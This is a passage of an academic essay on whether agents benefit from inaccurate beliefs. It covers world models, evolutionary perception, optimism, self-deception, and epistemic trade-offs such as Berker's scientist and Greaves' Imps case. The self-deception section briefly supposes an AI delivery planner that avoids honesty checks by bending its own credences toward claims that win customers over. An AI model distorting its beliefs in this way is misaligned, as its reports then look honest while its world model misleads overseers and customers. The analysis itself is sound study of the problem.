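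Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents that failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. They trained these agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error fell as the goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem predicts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random. An agent that randomizes still has to learn how its environment works, although its choices give a less precise estimate. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

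*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, however, that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent pursuing only immediate results need not learn the transition probabilities at all. For rare events, the permitted error can be many times the probability itself, so a generally competent agent may be badly wrong about an unlikely disaster.

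The theorem also leaves open how the agent uses what it has learned. Richens and colleagues stress that the information is in the agent's policy, the rule that maps situations and goals to actions, and that they have not shown that the agent plans with it. The agent could route vans as if the chance of a clear road were 0.6 but answer customers' questions as if it were 0.9.

### Whether evolution favors accurate perception

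Natural selection is a useful test of these ideas because it favors whatever increases reproduction, whether or not it makes perception accurate. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue that it drives accurate perception to extinction, a view often summarized as "fitness beats truth". *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If the frog can see only a few colors, it does better when they show how good each pool is for its eggs than when they show how salty the pool is. Colors that showed saltiness would distinguish water that is too fresh from water that is too salty, which the frog can't use because both are equally bad for the eggs. In simulations by Hoffman and his colleagues, agents that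 saw how good things were for them took over the population, and those that saw the true order of the quantities died out.

Those agents had only one task, but Berke and colleagues reran the contest with agents that had more than one. The agents foraged for a resource that came in 11 quantities, and each agent saw each quantity as either red or green. An agent had to use the same color scheme for all of its tasks. Berke and colleagues called a scheme veridical if it preserved the order of the quantities, for example by showing 1 to 5 as red and 6 to 11 as green. A population of 1,000 agents started with random schemes. In each generation, the agents made 100 choices and reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, with occasional mutations.

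Veridical schemes came to dominate in 8% of the simulations with one task, 12% with five, more than half with 200 and 97% with 2,000. Two tasks were enough if they were very different. When the payoffs for two tasks barely overlapped, veridical schemes won every time, and when they overlapped by about half, veridical schemes won 91% of the time. A frog, for example, might want fresh water for finding food and moderately salty water for its eggs, so a scheme designed for one purpose is a poor guide to the other.

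This result depends on the agent being unable to change its color scheme between tasks. Otherwise it could use a different convenient scheme for each one. Berke and colleagues argue that human vision is constrained in this way, since an optical illusion persists after we learn that it is one, but they acknowledge that this is controversial. The result also requires that the tasks far outnumber the dimensions an agent can perceive. An agent with enough dimensions could devote one to each task, and a large neural network may have enough. The theorem on general agents would still apply to such a network, but the network's knowledge could be spread over many special-purpose pieces rather than kept in one model that serves all of its goals.

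Critics have also questioned what Hoffman and his colleagues mean by accurate perception. The Psychonomic Society's *True enough* retells a story in which a friend of Wittgenstein's says that people once thought the sun went around the earth because it looks that way. Wittgenstein asks how it would have looked if the earth were turning. It would have looked the same, so what people saw wasn't false. Similarly, if the frog sees only good and bad pools, it is right about its eggs' chances and has no view about salt. Its ignorance suits its goals, but it doesn't mistake a bad pool for a good one. The single-task simulations are evidence that selection can favor leaving things out, but much weaker evidence that it favors false beliefs.

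### When hope is itself worth having

Levinstein's derivation sets aside any value that a belief has apart from the decisions it informs, such as the pleasure of thinking that your colleagues are fond of you. Counting that value changes the case for accuracy. Brunnermeier and Parker, in *Optimal Expectations* (2005), model people who enjoy looking forward to good outcomes. Someone who expects to be rich is happier today but saves too little. In their model, people hold whichever beliefs give them the highest average well-being over their lives, counting both the enjoyment and the effects of the bad decisions.

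A simplified version shows how the trade-off works. Let *p* be the true probability of a good outcome and *c* the person's credence in it. Hope is worth *w* per unit of credence, and a mistaken credence costs half the square of the error, as it did for the agent betting at random prices. Well-being is then

$$W(c) = wc - \tfrac{1}{2}(c-p)^2$$

Raising *c* slightly adds hope at a rate of *w* and losses from mistakes at a rate of *c* − *p*. These rates are equal at *c* = *p* + *w*, so the best credence exceeds the true probability by *w*, unless that would take it above 1. If *p* is 0.6 and *w* is 0.1, the best credence is 0.7. Compared with an accurate credence of 0.6, it adds 0.01 in hope and 0.005 in losses from mistakes.

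The first small departure from the truth does almost no harm. Raising the credence from 0.60 to 0.61 adds 0.001 in hope and loses only 0.00005 from a worse choice. The same pattern holds in Brunnermeier and Parker's full model, because someone who is already making the best choice loses very little from a slight change to it. Some optimism is therefore worth having, however small the value of hope. Higher stakes reduce the bias without removing it. If mistakes do ten times as much harm, the best credence in the example falls from 0.7 to 0.61.

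In the full model, people overestimate the returns on their own investments and buy lottery tickets that lose money on average. People with the same preferences and information can also disagree. In one example, an asset does well with probability 0.75. At the market price, 78% of people hold the asset and put that probability at 0.82, while the other 22% bet against it and put the probability at 0.38. Both groups have something to look forward to, and the two beliefs yield the same well-being.

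Whether accurate beliefs are best depends on what counts as well-being. If it excludes the pleasure of anticipation and memory, they are best in Brunnermeier and Parker's model too. Distorted beliefs never improve people's actions in that model, and people accept worse actions in exchange for the pleasure of hope.

A person who knew that the true probability was 0.6 could hardly also believe it was 0.7, so something other than the person's own reasoning has to set the belief. Brunnermeier and Parker treat this process as hard-wired and unconscious. Selection could also set the belief, without representing any probabilities. If agents start with random credences and some process keeps the agents with the highest *W*, the survivors will have credences near *p* + *w*, even if none of them chose to be optimistic.

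*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,714 participants had to identify patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. People were worse at recognizing those patterns, especially ambiguous ones. Paying more for correct answers reduced the bias only when extra effort could make the pattern clearer, whereas in the simple formula higher stakes always reduce it. The bias disappeared when the patterns promised a gain of money instead. Fear of bad outcomes therefore seems to distort beliefs more than hope for good ones. This fits the general idea that feelings about the future can make a belief worth having, but not the specific idea that people savor their prospects.

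### Self-deception as an aid to persuasion

A belief can also be useful because of its effect on other people. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people deceive themselves so they can deceive others more effectively. A job applicant who believes she is the best candidate may be more convincing than one who is pretending.

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and self-deception*, tested this in two experiments with 688 participants. Participants first took an intelligence test. Some then learned that they could earn money by persuading others, who played employers, that they had done well. A control group wasn't told this. Before anyone met an employer, the experimenters privately measured each participant's confidence that they were in the top two of a group. They asked for the probability *P* at which the participant would be indifferent between winning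 a prize with probability *P* and winning it if they were in the top two. This works much like the bet at an unknown price, since participants who misstate their confidence risk getting the worse gamble.

The participants who expected to persuade someone were significantly more overconfident, even though exaggerating in private could only cost them money. In a 2016 draft, Schwardmann and van der Weele put the difference at 50% and reported that these participants also responded less to objective feedback about their performance. To test whether confidence helps, the experimenters gave participants partly random feedback, which made some of them more confident by chance. Those participants were more persuasive when they met the employers, and greater ability can't explain the result because the increase in confidence was random.

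Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same two effects and a possible mechanism. When participants could look for information about their own performance, those who were going to persuade others searched in ways likely to bring them good news.

These studies make it hard to dismiss strategic self-deception, although they concern beliefs about one's own test results over a short period, when overconfidence has had little time to do damage. They don't show that a false belief works better than a good lie. Suppose that persuasion is worth *v* per unit of confidence that the listener sees, and that the loss from a mistaken credence is again half the square of the error. A speaker with perfect control over her voice and face should believe *p* and display complete certainty, which makes both her decisions and her persuasion as good as possible. A speaker who can't help showing what she believes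 can only display the credence she holds, and the best credence for her to hold is *p* + *v*.

Self-deception helps speakers persuade others because they find it hard to say convincingly what they don't believe. Trying to make a system honest by checking its reports against its beliefs can also create an incentive for self-deception. Suppose the delivery firm rewards its planner for winning over customers and penalizes every statement that contradicts the planner's credence. The planner can then earn the reward and avoid the penalty by raising its credence in whatever claims win customers over. Its reports then match its beliefs, but only because its world model has become less accurate.

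### When one kind of error costs more than the other

The psychologists Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle argue that evolution favors biased beliefs when one kind of error does more harm than its opposite. A walker who jumps away from a stick loses a moment, while one who steps on a snake may die. On this view, people have inherited a useful bias from ancestors who too readily took sticks for snakes.

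The unequal costs do matter, but they determine when to act, and an agent can take full account of them without changing what it believes. Suppose a needless jump costs 1 and failing to jump away from a snake costs 99. The walker should jump if

$$Cr(\text{snake}) > \frac{1}{1+99} = 0.01$$

She jumps at an accurate credence of 0.05, even though she thinks the thing on the path is almost certainly a stick. The same formula applies to one of Levinstein's examples, in which Alice loses 2 units of utility if she carries an umbrella on a dry day and 3 if she is caught in the rain without one. Alice should take the umbrella if her credence in rain is above 2/5. If the rain became more unpleasant, the threshold would fall but her credence would not change.

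Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett discussed this reply in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), where they looked for false beliefs that are useful because they are false. They pointed out that cautious behavior doesn't have to come from a false belief. Of the candidates they examined, they accepted only positive illusions, such as an inflated view of one's own abilities. Those are also the beliefs that bring a direct benefit through hope and persuasion.

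The bias does help if the agent can't adjust its threshold. Suppose the walker's reflexes make her jump only when her credence that there is a snake is at least 0.5. If the evidence supports 0.05, raising her credence to 0.5 could save her life. But she may also use that credence to decide whether to call a snake catcher, who charges 30 for a visit that is worth 100 to her if there is a snake. At a credence of 0.05, the visit is worth 5 to her, so she doesn't call. At 0.5 it seems to be worth 50, so she calls and loses 25 on average. Distorting a credence to correct a flaw in one decision does more harm when more decisions depend on that credence.

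The flaw can also be in the agent's preferences. Brunnermeier and Parker mention work by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole in which people whose preferences change over time can gain from distorting their beliefs. For example, someone who knows she will be tempted to abandon a worthwhile project might do better if she overestimated its chances of success. Brunnermeier and Parker also note that many economic environments favor people who take more risks, so optimism could help someone who is too cautious. In both cases the false belief compensates for a flaw in the person's preferences, and she would not need it if she could fix her impatience or caution directly.

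A developer can create such a flaw by accident. Suppose the delivery firm's software makes the short promise whenever the planner's credence in clear roads is above 0.5, although the payoffs call for a threshold of about 0.73. On a route where the roads are clear six days in ten, an accurate credence of 0.6 leads to the short promise and an average loss of 2, while a credence of 0.4 leads to the long promise and a gain of 2. If the firm trains the planner on profit without changing the software, the planner will learn to underestimate the chance of clear roads. If the firm raises the threshold to 0.73, the accurate credence also leads to the long promise and a gain of 2.

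## Accepting one false belief to gain many true ones

In these cases, a false belief pays because the agent wants something besides the truth, such as hope, persuasion or protection from a badly set threshold. But even an agent that wanted only accurate beliefs could have a reason to adopt a false one, if holding it would make enough of its other beliefs more accurate. Philosophers call this an epistemic trade-off. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it first among the objections to epistemic consequentialism, the view that which beliefs are rational depends on how well they promote epistemic goods such as accuracy. The argument has three premises and an awkward conclusion:

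1. Accuracy is the epistemic good.
2. The rational belief is whichever one best promotes the epistemic good.
3. Holding one belief can affect how accurate the agent's other beliefs are.
4. So it can be rational to believe something against conclusive evidence.

If an agent adopts a credence to make its other credences more accurate, that credence depends on the consequences of holding it. This makes the agent's world model dishonest by the definition of an honest world model, even though the agent cares only about the truth. If the argument is sound, giving an agent the goal of accuracy is not enough to keep its world model honest.

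### The atheist who needs a grant

The best-known example goes back to the philosopher Roderick Firth in 1978. *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* (Berker, 2013) uses a later version by Richard Fumerton. A scientist has thought hard about whether God exists and concluded that he doesn't. Her only chance of funding is a religious organization that gives grants to believers, and she lies too badly to fool its review board. If she gets the grant, her research will give her many new true beliefs and correct many false ones. Adopting one belief she considers false would therefore make her beliefs much more accurate overall. Berker expects most people to agree that believing in God for this reason would not be epistemically rational.

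Critics of utilitarianism object that it ignores the separateness of persons, because it justifies harming one person whenever others gain enough. Berker argues that epistemic consequentialism likewise ignores the separateness of propositions. In his view, whether a belief about God is justified does not depend on whether it helps someone form true beliefs about chemistry. He thinks such trades are debatable in ethics, but that "the epistemic separateness of propositions is nonnegotiable".

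A consequentialist could answer that only the accuracy of present beliefs counts, which would exclude the scientist's future discoveries. Berker finds this unmotivated, since it's unclear why someone who values true beliefs wouldn't care about having them tomorrow. The restriction also doesn't rule out every case of accepting a false belief to gain true ones. Suppose you learn that exactly one of three equally plausible claims is false, but you can't work out which, so you go back to believing all three. You now have two true beliefs and one false one, all at the same time, yet you should have suspended judgment.

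This example is a problem for theories that count true and false beliefs, but not for the Brier penalty. Believing all three claims with certainty gives a total penalty of 1, while a credence of 2/3 in each gives 0.67. So scoring credences with a proper rule removes some bad trades.

Judging methods by their results does not remove all the counterexamples either. Berker imagines someone who concludes, of every whole number he considers, that it isn't prime. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, so the share of his beliefs that are true approaches 100%, but his belief that 7 isn't prime is still unjustified. Berker's follow-up paper, *The Rejection of Epistemic Consequentialism* (2013), treats such cases as products of a general recipe, so a theory that avoids one is likely to face another.

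### Five test cases for epistemic decision theory

Hilary Greaves posed the problem in terms of credences in 2013, which let her apply decision theory to it. The options are the credences an agent could adopt, and the utility is their accuracy. Decision theorists disagree about how to rate options. Evidential decision theory rates an option by what the agent should expect on learning that it had chosen it, while causal decision theory rates it by what choosing it would bring about. The ratings can differ when a choice is a sign of something about the world that it doesn't cause.

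Greaves compared the epistemic versions of these theories in five cases. In the table, *x* is the agent's credence in the claim in the second column, and the verdicts assume the Brier penalty.

| Case | Claim | How *x* is linked to the facts | Evidential verdict | Causal verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | An employee will be promoted | Her boss dislikes confidence, so the chance is 1 − *x* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
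| Leap | A jumper will clear a chasm | Confidence helps, so the chance is *x* | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Embezzlement | A colleague is guilty, as the evidence conclusively shows | The colleague predicted *x*, and with chance *x* scrambled files containing *n* statements | 0 if *n* > 4 | 1 |
| Arrogance | The agent is arrogant | *x* has no effect, but on learning *x* the agent would put the probability at 1 − *x* | 0.5 | Whatever it already is |
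| Imps | A child is on the lawn, in plain view | Each of *n* other children will come out with chance 1 − *x*/2 | 0 if *n* > 4 | 0 if *n* > 4 |

In Promotion, 0.5 is the only credence that equals the chance it produces, and it is the best credence under both theories. In Leap, every credence equals the chance it produces, so the evidence doesn't favor any of them. The expected penalty for credence *x* is *x*(1 − *x*), which is zero when *x* is 0 or 1, so under both theories the jumper should be certain of either success or failure. A forecaster rewarded according to its score has the same incentive when its forecasts affect events.

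The theories disagree about the embezzlement case. The colleague has already either scrambled the files or left them alone. If the employee found herself believing that he was innocent, that would be a sign that the files were intact, so she should believe it according to the evidential theory. The causal theory implies that she should believe what the evidence shows, because her belief can't unscramble the files.

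The causal theory has more trouble with Arrogance. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.2 that he is arrogant. He can't change how arrogant he is by changing his mind, so by his present credence, 0.2 has the best expected score. But once he notices that he has settled on 0.2, he should think the probability is 0.8. Only a credence of 0.5 stays the same after he notices it. Greaves found that a variant of the causal theory handles most of the cases well. Joyce and Weatherson (2019) point out in *Accuracy and the Imps* that Imps is the only case that is a problem for every form of consequentialism Greaves discusses.

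### Working through the Imps case

Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Another *n* children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse nearby. If she is certain that the child in front of her is there, each of the others has a one-half chance of coming out. If she is certain that the child is not there, they will all come out. In general, each comes out with probability 1 − *x*/2, where *x* is her credence that the child in front of her is there.

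Emily knows all this, so she can set her credence about each of the others to the chance that her choice of *x* produces. The expected Brier penalty for a credence that equals the chance is the chance times one minus the chance. Her total expected penalty is therefore

$$(1-x)^2 + n\cdot\frac{x}{2}\left(1-\frac{x}{2}\right)$$

| Credence in the visible child | *n* = 2 | *n* = 4 | *n* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
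| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |

With ten other children, believing her eyes costs Emily 2.5, and denying what she sees costs her only 1. We can find the turning point by rearranging the formula:

$$1 + \frac{n-4}{4}\left(1-(1-x)^2\right)$$

The expression in the second pair of brackets grows from 0 to 1 as *x* does. If *n* is less than 4, the penalty falls as Emily's credence rises, so she should believe in the child. If *n* is 4, the penalty is the same for every credence. When *n* is greater than 4, her best credence is 0.

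Emily's scoring rule is strictly proper, but that discourages false beliefs only when the chances are fixed, and here they depend on her credence. Switching to the logarithmic penalty doesn't help much. It keeps her from lowering her credence to 0, because the penalty for a credence of 0 in something true is infinite. But with ten other children, she can still cut her expected penalty from 6.9 to 4.2 by lowering her credence from 1 to about 0.06.

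### Is accuracy the epistemic good?

In *The Right in the Good*, Littlejohn argues that the fundamental epistemic good is knowledge, not accuracy, because the value of an epistemic state is connected to its ability to give us reasons. This change alone doesn't rule out the trade, since the scientist could give up one piece of knowledge about God and gain a great deal of knowledge about her research. Berker makes the same point about any good that a person can have for some propositions and lack for others.

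Littlejohn therefore also denies that knowledge is the kind of good we should promote. Knowing things is good, but a belief doesn't become rational just because it is part of the option that yields the most knowledge. This second claim is the one that rules out adopting one false belief to gain many true ones, and someone could accept it while still holding that accuracy is the good.

Switching to Littlejohn's value theory means giving up the accuracy arguments for coherent credences and for Bayes' rule, along with the idea that a scoring rule measures what is valuable about a forecast. On his account, partial beliefs lack the feature that makes a full belief good, so that feature can't justify rules for credences. He also worries that the usual scoring measures record only how far credences fall short of the ideal. An agent with no credences has a penalty of zero, so unless being nearly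 right earns some credit, an agent seems to do best by having no opinions whenever that is possible.

### Duties that limit what accuracy can justify

Berker instead rejects the premise that rational beliefs are those that best promote the good. He mentions two alternatives. On the first, a belief is justified when the believer's evidence supports it. On the second, which comes from John Broome, rationality has requirements, such as not believing both a claim and its negation, that hold whether or not meeting them leads to anything valuable. On the first view, Emily must believe that the child she sees is there, even if denying it would give her many true beliefs about the children in the summerhouse.

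Joyce and Weatherson reply that an absolute ban on trade-offs forbids too much. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain next week and 0.4 that it won't. Like the earlier pair of 0.6 and 0.6, these credences are dominated by 0.5 and 0.5. But moving to 0.5 would make his credence in the false claim less accurate. If he may never make one credence less accurate to improve their overall accuracy, he can refuse to move and remain incoherent. Joyce and Weatherson suspect that every argument for coherence would fail for the same reason. Berker could say that rationality requires coherence directly, as Broome says it requires consistency, but he would then need another explanation of what is wrong with incoherent credences.

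A ban on trades between propositions also allows some strange cases. *Epistemic deontology, epistemic trade-offs, and Kant's formula of humanity* (Andow, 2023) describes Tatiana, the last child on earth who believes in fairies. She believes on a whim, against compelling evidence. Unknown to her, one fairy is still alive, and there is a 50% chance that it will die if she stops believing. Her belief makes its own truth more likely, so no other proposition is involved, but the belief still seems irrational.

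Andow looks for a principle that forbids such beliefs without being tailored to the examples, and finds it in Kant's rule that we must treat rational agency, including our own, as an end and never merely as a means. To satisfy a whim, Tatiana risks frustrating her own later plans, so she treats her agency merely as a means. A harder case is someone who accepts an unsupported belief because a fairy promises her many true ones in return. Better knowledge would help her pursue her ends, so she can claim to be serving her rational agency.

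Andow compares the person who takes the fairy's offer to someone who tells a well-meant lie. Suppose you want to go down a frightening water slide, and a friend tells you to sit at the top until you feel ready, knowing that you will slip straight down. Your friend helps you do what you wanted but bypasses your judgment about how to do it. The person who takes the offer does this to herself. She has to accept the belief as true, so the part of her that believes it can't know about the plan.

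This account gives a reason for the ban, but it relies on Kant's ethics, which Andow doesn't try to defend, and perhaps on people having some voluntary control over what they believe. He also concedes that we plausibly have a duty to make such trades sometimes to improve ourselves, although the stricter duty against self-deception would override it. The account doesn't cover machine training that keeps whichever predictor scores best, because that process doesn't deceive itself or disrespect anyone's agency. In Emily's garden, it would still keep the predictor that denies the child is there.

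### Accepting the trade

Richard Pettigrew, who defends accuracy as the only epistemic good, accepts the conclusion and distrusts the intuitions against it. Those intuitions may come from ordinary life, where following the evidence is almost always the way to have accurate beliefs. We may therefore condemn any departure from the evidence, even in a magical garden where the departure makes our beliefs more accurate overall.

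In *Epistemic Consequentialism: Haters Gonna Hate*, Nathaniel Sharadin criticizes the comparison between propositions and persons. Even philosophers who insist on the separateness of persons allow some trades between them. John Rawls, for instance, would have the best-off members of society forgo gains that do nothing for the worst-off. A complete ban would forbid giving one person a mild headache to save five billion lives. So if propositions are separate as persons are, some epistemic trades should be permissible too. If they are separate in another way, the critics have to explain how without assuming that trades are forbidden. Sharadin seems right about the comparison, though Berker could drop it and keep his cases.

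Sharadin also questions the cases by adding an inept scientist whose grant would lead to only a few trivial discoveries. Believing in God to get the grant seems even less reasonable for her than for the original scientist. He argues that if she has less reason to believe, the original scientist must have had some reason, so promoting accuracy does give some reason to believe.

The comparison doesn't establish this, because one scientist may seem more reasonable only because they are offered the better bargain. Believing in God for a million dollars also seems more reasonable than believing for ten, but few people would conclude that money is an epistemic reason.

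If being rational means accepting the trade, then when a rational Emily reports that the lawn is empty, a listener learns nothing about the lawn without also knowing who is in the summerhouse. Emily can't rely on her belief when she acts, either. If she is about to push a mower across the grass, ten accurate credences about the other children won't make up for the inaccurate one about the child in front of her.

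### Scoring every proposition

Joyce and Weatherson argue that taking the bribe doesn't make Emily's beliefs more accurate. With ten other children, the calculation above scores only 11 propositions, but Emily's credences in those 11 commit her to credences in all their combinations. One of these combinations is the claim that the visible child is there if and only if the first summerhouse child comes out. If Emily believes her eyes, her credence in this claim is 0.5. If she takes the bribe, her credence is 0 even though the claim is true.

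Eleven yes-or-no questions give 2,048 complete descriptions of the garden. An honest Emily spreads her credence evenly over the 1,024 descriptions that include the visible child. If she takes the bribe, she puts all of it on a single false description. Added up over all 2,048 descriptions, her Brier penalty is just under 1 if she is honest and 2 if she takes the bribe. Joyce and Weatherson prove that scoring every proposition built from these descriptions gives the same ranking, with an average penalty of about 0.25 for honesty and 0.5 for the bribe, which is the worst any coherent agent can do. They extend the result to other proper rules that meet a few weak conditions.

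They have a reason for scoring this way that doesn't involve imps. Suppose one forecaster expects a single storm, with a 75% chance that it comes on Wednesday and a 25% chance that it comes on Thursday. Another forecasts no storm all week. The storm comes on Thursday. If we score each day separately, the first forecaster's total penalty is 1.125 and the second's is 1, although only the first expected a storm. If we instead score the three possibilities of a Wednesday storm, a Thursday storm and no storm, the penalties are 1.125 and 2.

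The drawback of the broader measure is that it gives countless compound claims nobody has considered as much weight as the claims people care about. An agent that values accuracy because it will face certain bets, as in Levinstein's argument, has no reason to score itself this way. Joyce and Weatherson allow that there could be practical reasons, but not epistemic ones, to favor a few important propositions. Anyone who grades a predictor on a fixed list of questions is still using the narrow measure, under which accepting the false belief improves the overall score.

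The broader measure also rules out only the complete bribe. If Emily has a credence of *x* in the visible child and matches her other credences to the chances, her expected penalty over the complete descriptions is

$$1 + (2x^2-4x+1)\left[\left(\tfrac{x}{2}\right)^2+\left(1-\tfrac{x}{2}\right)^2\right]^n$$

With ten other children, this is 0.999 at *x* = 1 and 0.994 at *x* = 0.4. The gain is tiny, but Emily gets it by doubting that a child she can plainly see is there. With three other children, she does best on the narrow measure by believing what she sees, but on the broader measure by having a credence of about 0.65.

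Joyce and Weatherson acknowledge that smaller bribes may succeed, and give a simpler example. Someone has credences of 0.9 in one claim and 0.5 in another, both matching the chances. If she raises the 0.9 to 0.91, the second claim will become certain to be true, and she can fully believe it. Her expected penalty over the two claims falls from 0.34 to 0.09, and scoring all the combinations of the two claims also favors the change. They leave this case open, though they suggest the consequentialist might escape it by asking which credences are most accurate now, rather than which would cause the most accuracy.

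## Whether a belief is judged as a state or as an act

Joyce and Weatherson suggested asking which credences are most accurate now, rather than which would cause the most accuracy. Their suggestion needs an account of why these questions have different answers. Konek and Levinstein (2017) offer one in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*. They distinguish adopting a credence, which is an act we judge by what it causes, from having a credence, which is a state we judge by how well it fits the world as it is while the agent is in that state. They accept that if Emily wants only accuracy, taking the imps' bribe is her best act, but they hold that she is epistemically irrational once she has taken it.

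### Direction of fit

The distinction goes back to an example by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what she thinks he is buying. If butter is on his list and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective wrote down butter and he bought margarine, the mistake is in her record.

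Philosophers describe this as a difference in direction of fit. The world is supposed to match a desire, while a belief is supposed to match the world. Konek and Levinstein treat this as a claim about value. An act is good to the extent that it makes the world as the agent wants it, and a belief is good to the extent that it is accurate. A detective who slipped butter into the man's basket would make her record accurate, but she would be changing the basket to fit a list, which is the shopper's job.

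On this view, judging the adoption of a belief by the accuracy it produces is a practical evaluation, even if accuracy is the only goal, because we could judge any other act the same way. For example, reading your sister's diary might give you many true beliefs, but you aren't epistemically irrational if you don't read it.

### The two standards as formulas

Let *P*ₓ(*w*) be the probability of a possible world *w* when the agent has the credences *x*, and let *I*(*y*, *w*) be the penalty for the credences *y* in that world. In simplified notation, the two standards are:

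$$\text{Act: choose the } x \text{ that minimizes } \sum_w P_x(w)\, I(x,w)$$

$$\text{State: } x \text{ is acceptable if } \sum_w P_x(w)\, I(x,w) \le \sum_w P_x(w)\, I(y,w) \text{ for every } y$$

Changing *x* in the first formula changes both the penalties and the probabilities. In the second, the probabilities stay fixed at those that correspond to the agent's actual credences while we compare the alternatives.

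For a single claim, let *f*(*x*) be the chance that it is true when the agent's credence is *x*. The expected Brier penalty for a credence of *y* is *f*(*x*)(1 − *f*(*x*)) + (*y* − *f*(*x*))². Only the second term depends on *y*, so the best-fitting credence is *f*(*x*), and a credence meets the state standard only if it is a fixed point, where *x* = *f*(*x*). Under the act standard, the first term also varies because the agent's choice of credence affects *f*(*x*), so the agent can lower its expected penalty by making the claim's truth easier to predict.

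| Case | Chance when the credence is *x* | Act standard | State standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 1 − *x* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leap | *x* | 0 or 1 | Any credence |
| Imps, with ten other children | 1 for the visible child, 1 − *x*/2 for each other child | 0 in the visible child, 1 in each other child | 1 in the visible child, 0.5 in each other child |

Both standards favor a credence of 0.5 in Promotion, but following the state standard doesn't lead the employee to it. If her credence is 0.8, her chance of promotion is 0.2, so a credence of 0.2 would fit better. But if she moved to 0.2, the chance would become 0.8. Konek and Levinstein accept this because, in their view, epistemic rationality rules out certain credences without telling you what to do.

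If Emily takes the bribe, all the children come out and her penalty is 1. She fails the state standard because she knows that a credence of 1 in all eleven children would fit this garden perfectly. But if she adopted those credences, each of the ten other children would have only a one-half chance of coming out, and her expected penalty would rise to 5. So adopting the credences that best fit her current garden can increase her penalty. If she instead believes that the child she sees is there and gives each of the others a credence of 0.5, her expected penalty is 2.5. That is higher than with the bribe, but she meets the state standard because no other credences would fit the resulting garden better.

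This verdict depends on more than a proper scoring rule. If Emily had credence 0 that the visible child is there, and used that credence to calculate expected accuracy, she would still expect it to score best. Konek and Levinstein therefore add a principle they call Deference to Chance, which requires an agent who knows the chances to use them, instead of her own credences, to estimate how accurate a belief is. They concede that the principle isn't fully general, since someone could invent a case that rewards misjudging the chances themselves. Emily's evidence that the child is there rules out the bribe, so the state standard relies on a requirement to respect evidence as well as on the value of accuracy.

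### Carr's dilemma

Carr asks where such a requirement gets its authority. In her main example, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. Your earlier credence in success, conditional on the teacher's claim, was 0.5, so Bayes' rule makes your new credence 0.5. The act standard requires 0 or 1, because either would guarantee perfect accuracy.

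Carr argues that your evidence permits a credence of 0.5. The teacher's information favors neither success nor failure. You might also have good evidence, perhaps from past experience or a brain scan, that you tend to stay unsure in such situations. And it would be odd if the same evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between.

The usual accuracy argument for Bayes' rule favors a credence of 0.5 because it scores every option with the same probabilities. If success has a probability of 0.5, the expected penalty is 0.25 for a credence of 0.5 and 0.5 for a credence of 1. Yet you know that if you adopted a credence of 1, you would succeed and your penalty would be zero. The calculation penalizes a credence of 1 for worlds in which you fall over, although you wouldn't have that credence in any of them. The result measures how close a function that assigns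 numbers to claims is to the truth, whether or not anyone has those credences. Carr concludes that it can't be the expected accuracy of anyone's belief.

If we count the effects of beliefs, we can say that rational belief aims at accuracy, but we lose Bayes' rule and sometimes coherence. If we ignore those effects, we keep the ordinary norms but can no longer justify them as ways of getting accurate beliefs. Carr prefers the second option but says its norms still need a justification. In *A modesty proposal* (2019), Carr again holds that only theories that ignore the effects can support the usual accuracy arguments.

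Konek and Levinstein reply with an analogy. You could make sure your partner likes her birthday present by buying socks and giving her a pill that makes her want them, or you could pay attention to what she wants and buy that. The pill may produce a better match, but paying attention is how to choose a good gift. They say the ordinary norms similarly help us become accurate in the right way, by fitting our credences to the world.

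The analogy makes the restriction attractive, but Carr wants "in the right way" explained. The state standard also doesn't fully recover Bayes' rule. In the handstand case, it permits every credence, while Bayes' rule requires 0.5.

Another of Carr's examples creates the opposite problem. Suppose the chance of success will differ from your credence by 0.5, unless your credence is 0.79, when the two will match. Carr uses this example against scoring credences by their distance from the chances, but it also applies to the state standard, which accepts only 0.79. Nothing you have learned seems to support that number. Konek and Levinstein could answer that 0.5 in Promotion is also accepted because it matches the chance, and few people object to it. But 0.5 may look reasonable there partly because someone with no evidence might say it anyway.

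### Claims with no acceptable credence

Michael Caie argues that rational credences can be incoherent, using self-referential claims such as one that is true exactly when your credence in it is at most 0.5. In Carr's version, the claim is that you will do the handstand. A credence of 0.5 in success guarantees success, so a credence of 0 in failure is exactly right. These two credences have a total Brier penalty of 0.25, while the best coherent pair, 0.5 and 0.5, has a penalty of 0.5. The act standard therefore favors credences that don't add up to 1.

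Under the state standard, no credence is acceptable. At 0.5 or below, success is certain, so a credence of 1 would fit better. Above 0.5, failure is certain, so 0 would fit better. Konek and Levinstein discuss a nearly identical case and accept the result. They compare it to a choice between two buttons whose payouts depend on which one you prefer. The button you prefer pays $50 and the other pays $100, so you always prefer the worse option. They blame the situation rather than the theory of rationality.

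This is a reasonable defense of a standard for evaluating beliefs, but it doesn't help a forecaster that must give a number. The difficulty arises only if the chance jumps suddenly as the credence changes, because if the chance changes continuously with the credence, the two must be equal somewhere between 0 and 1.

### Joyce's ratifiability test

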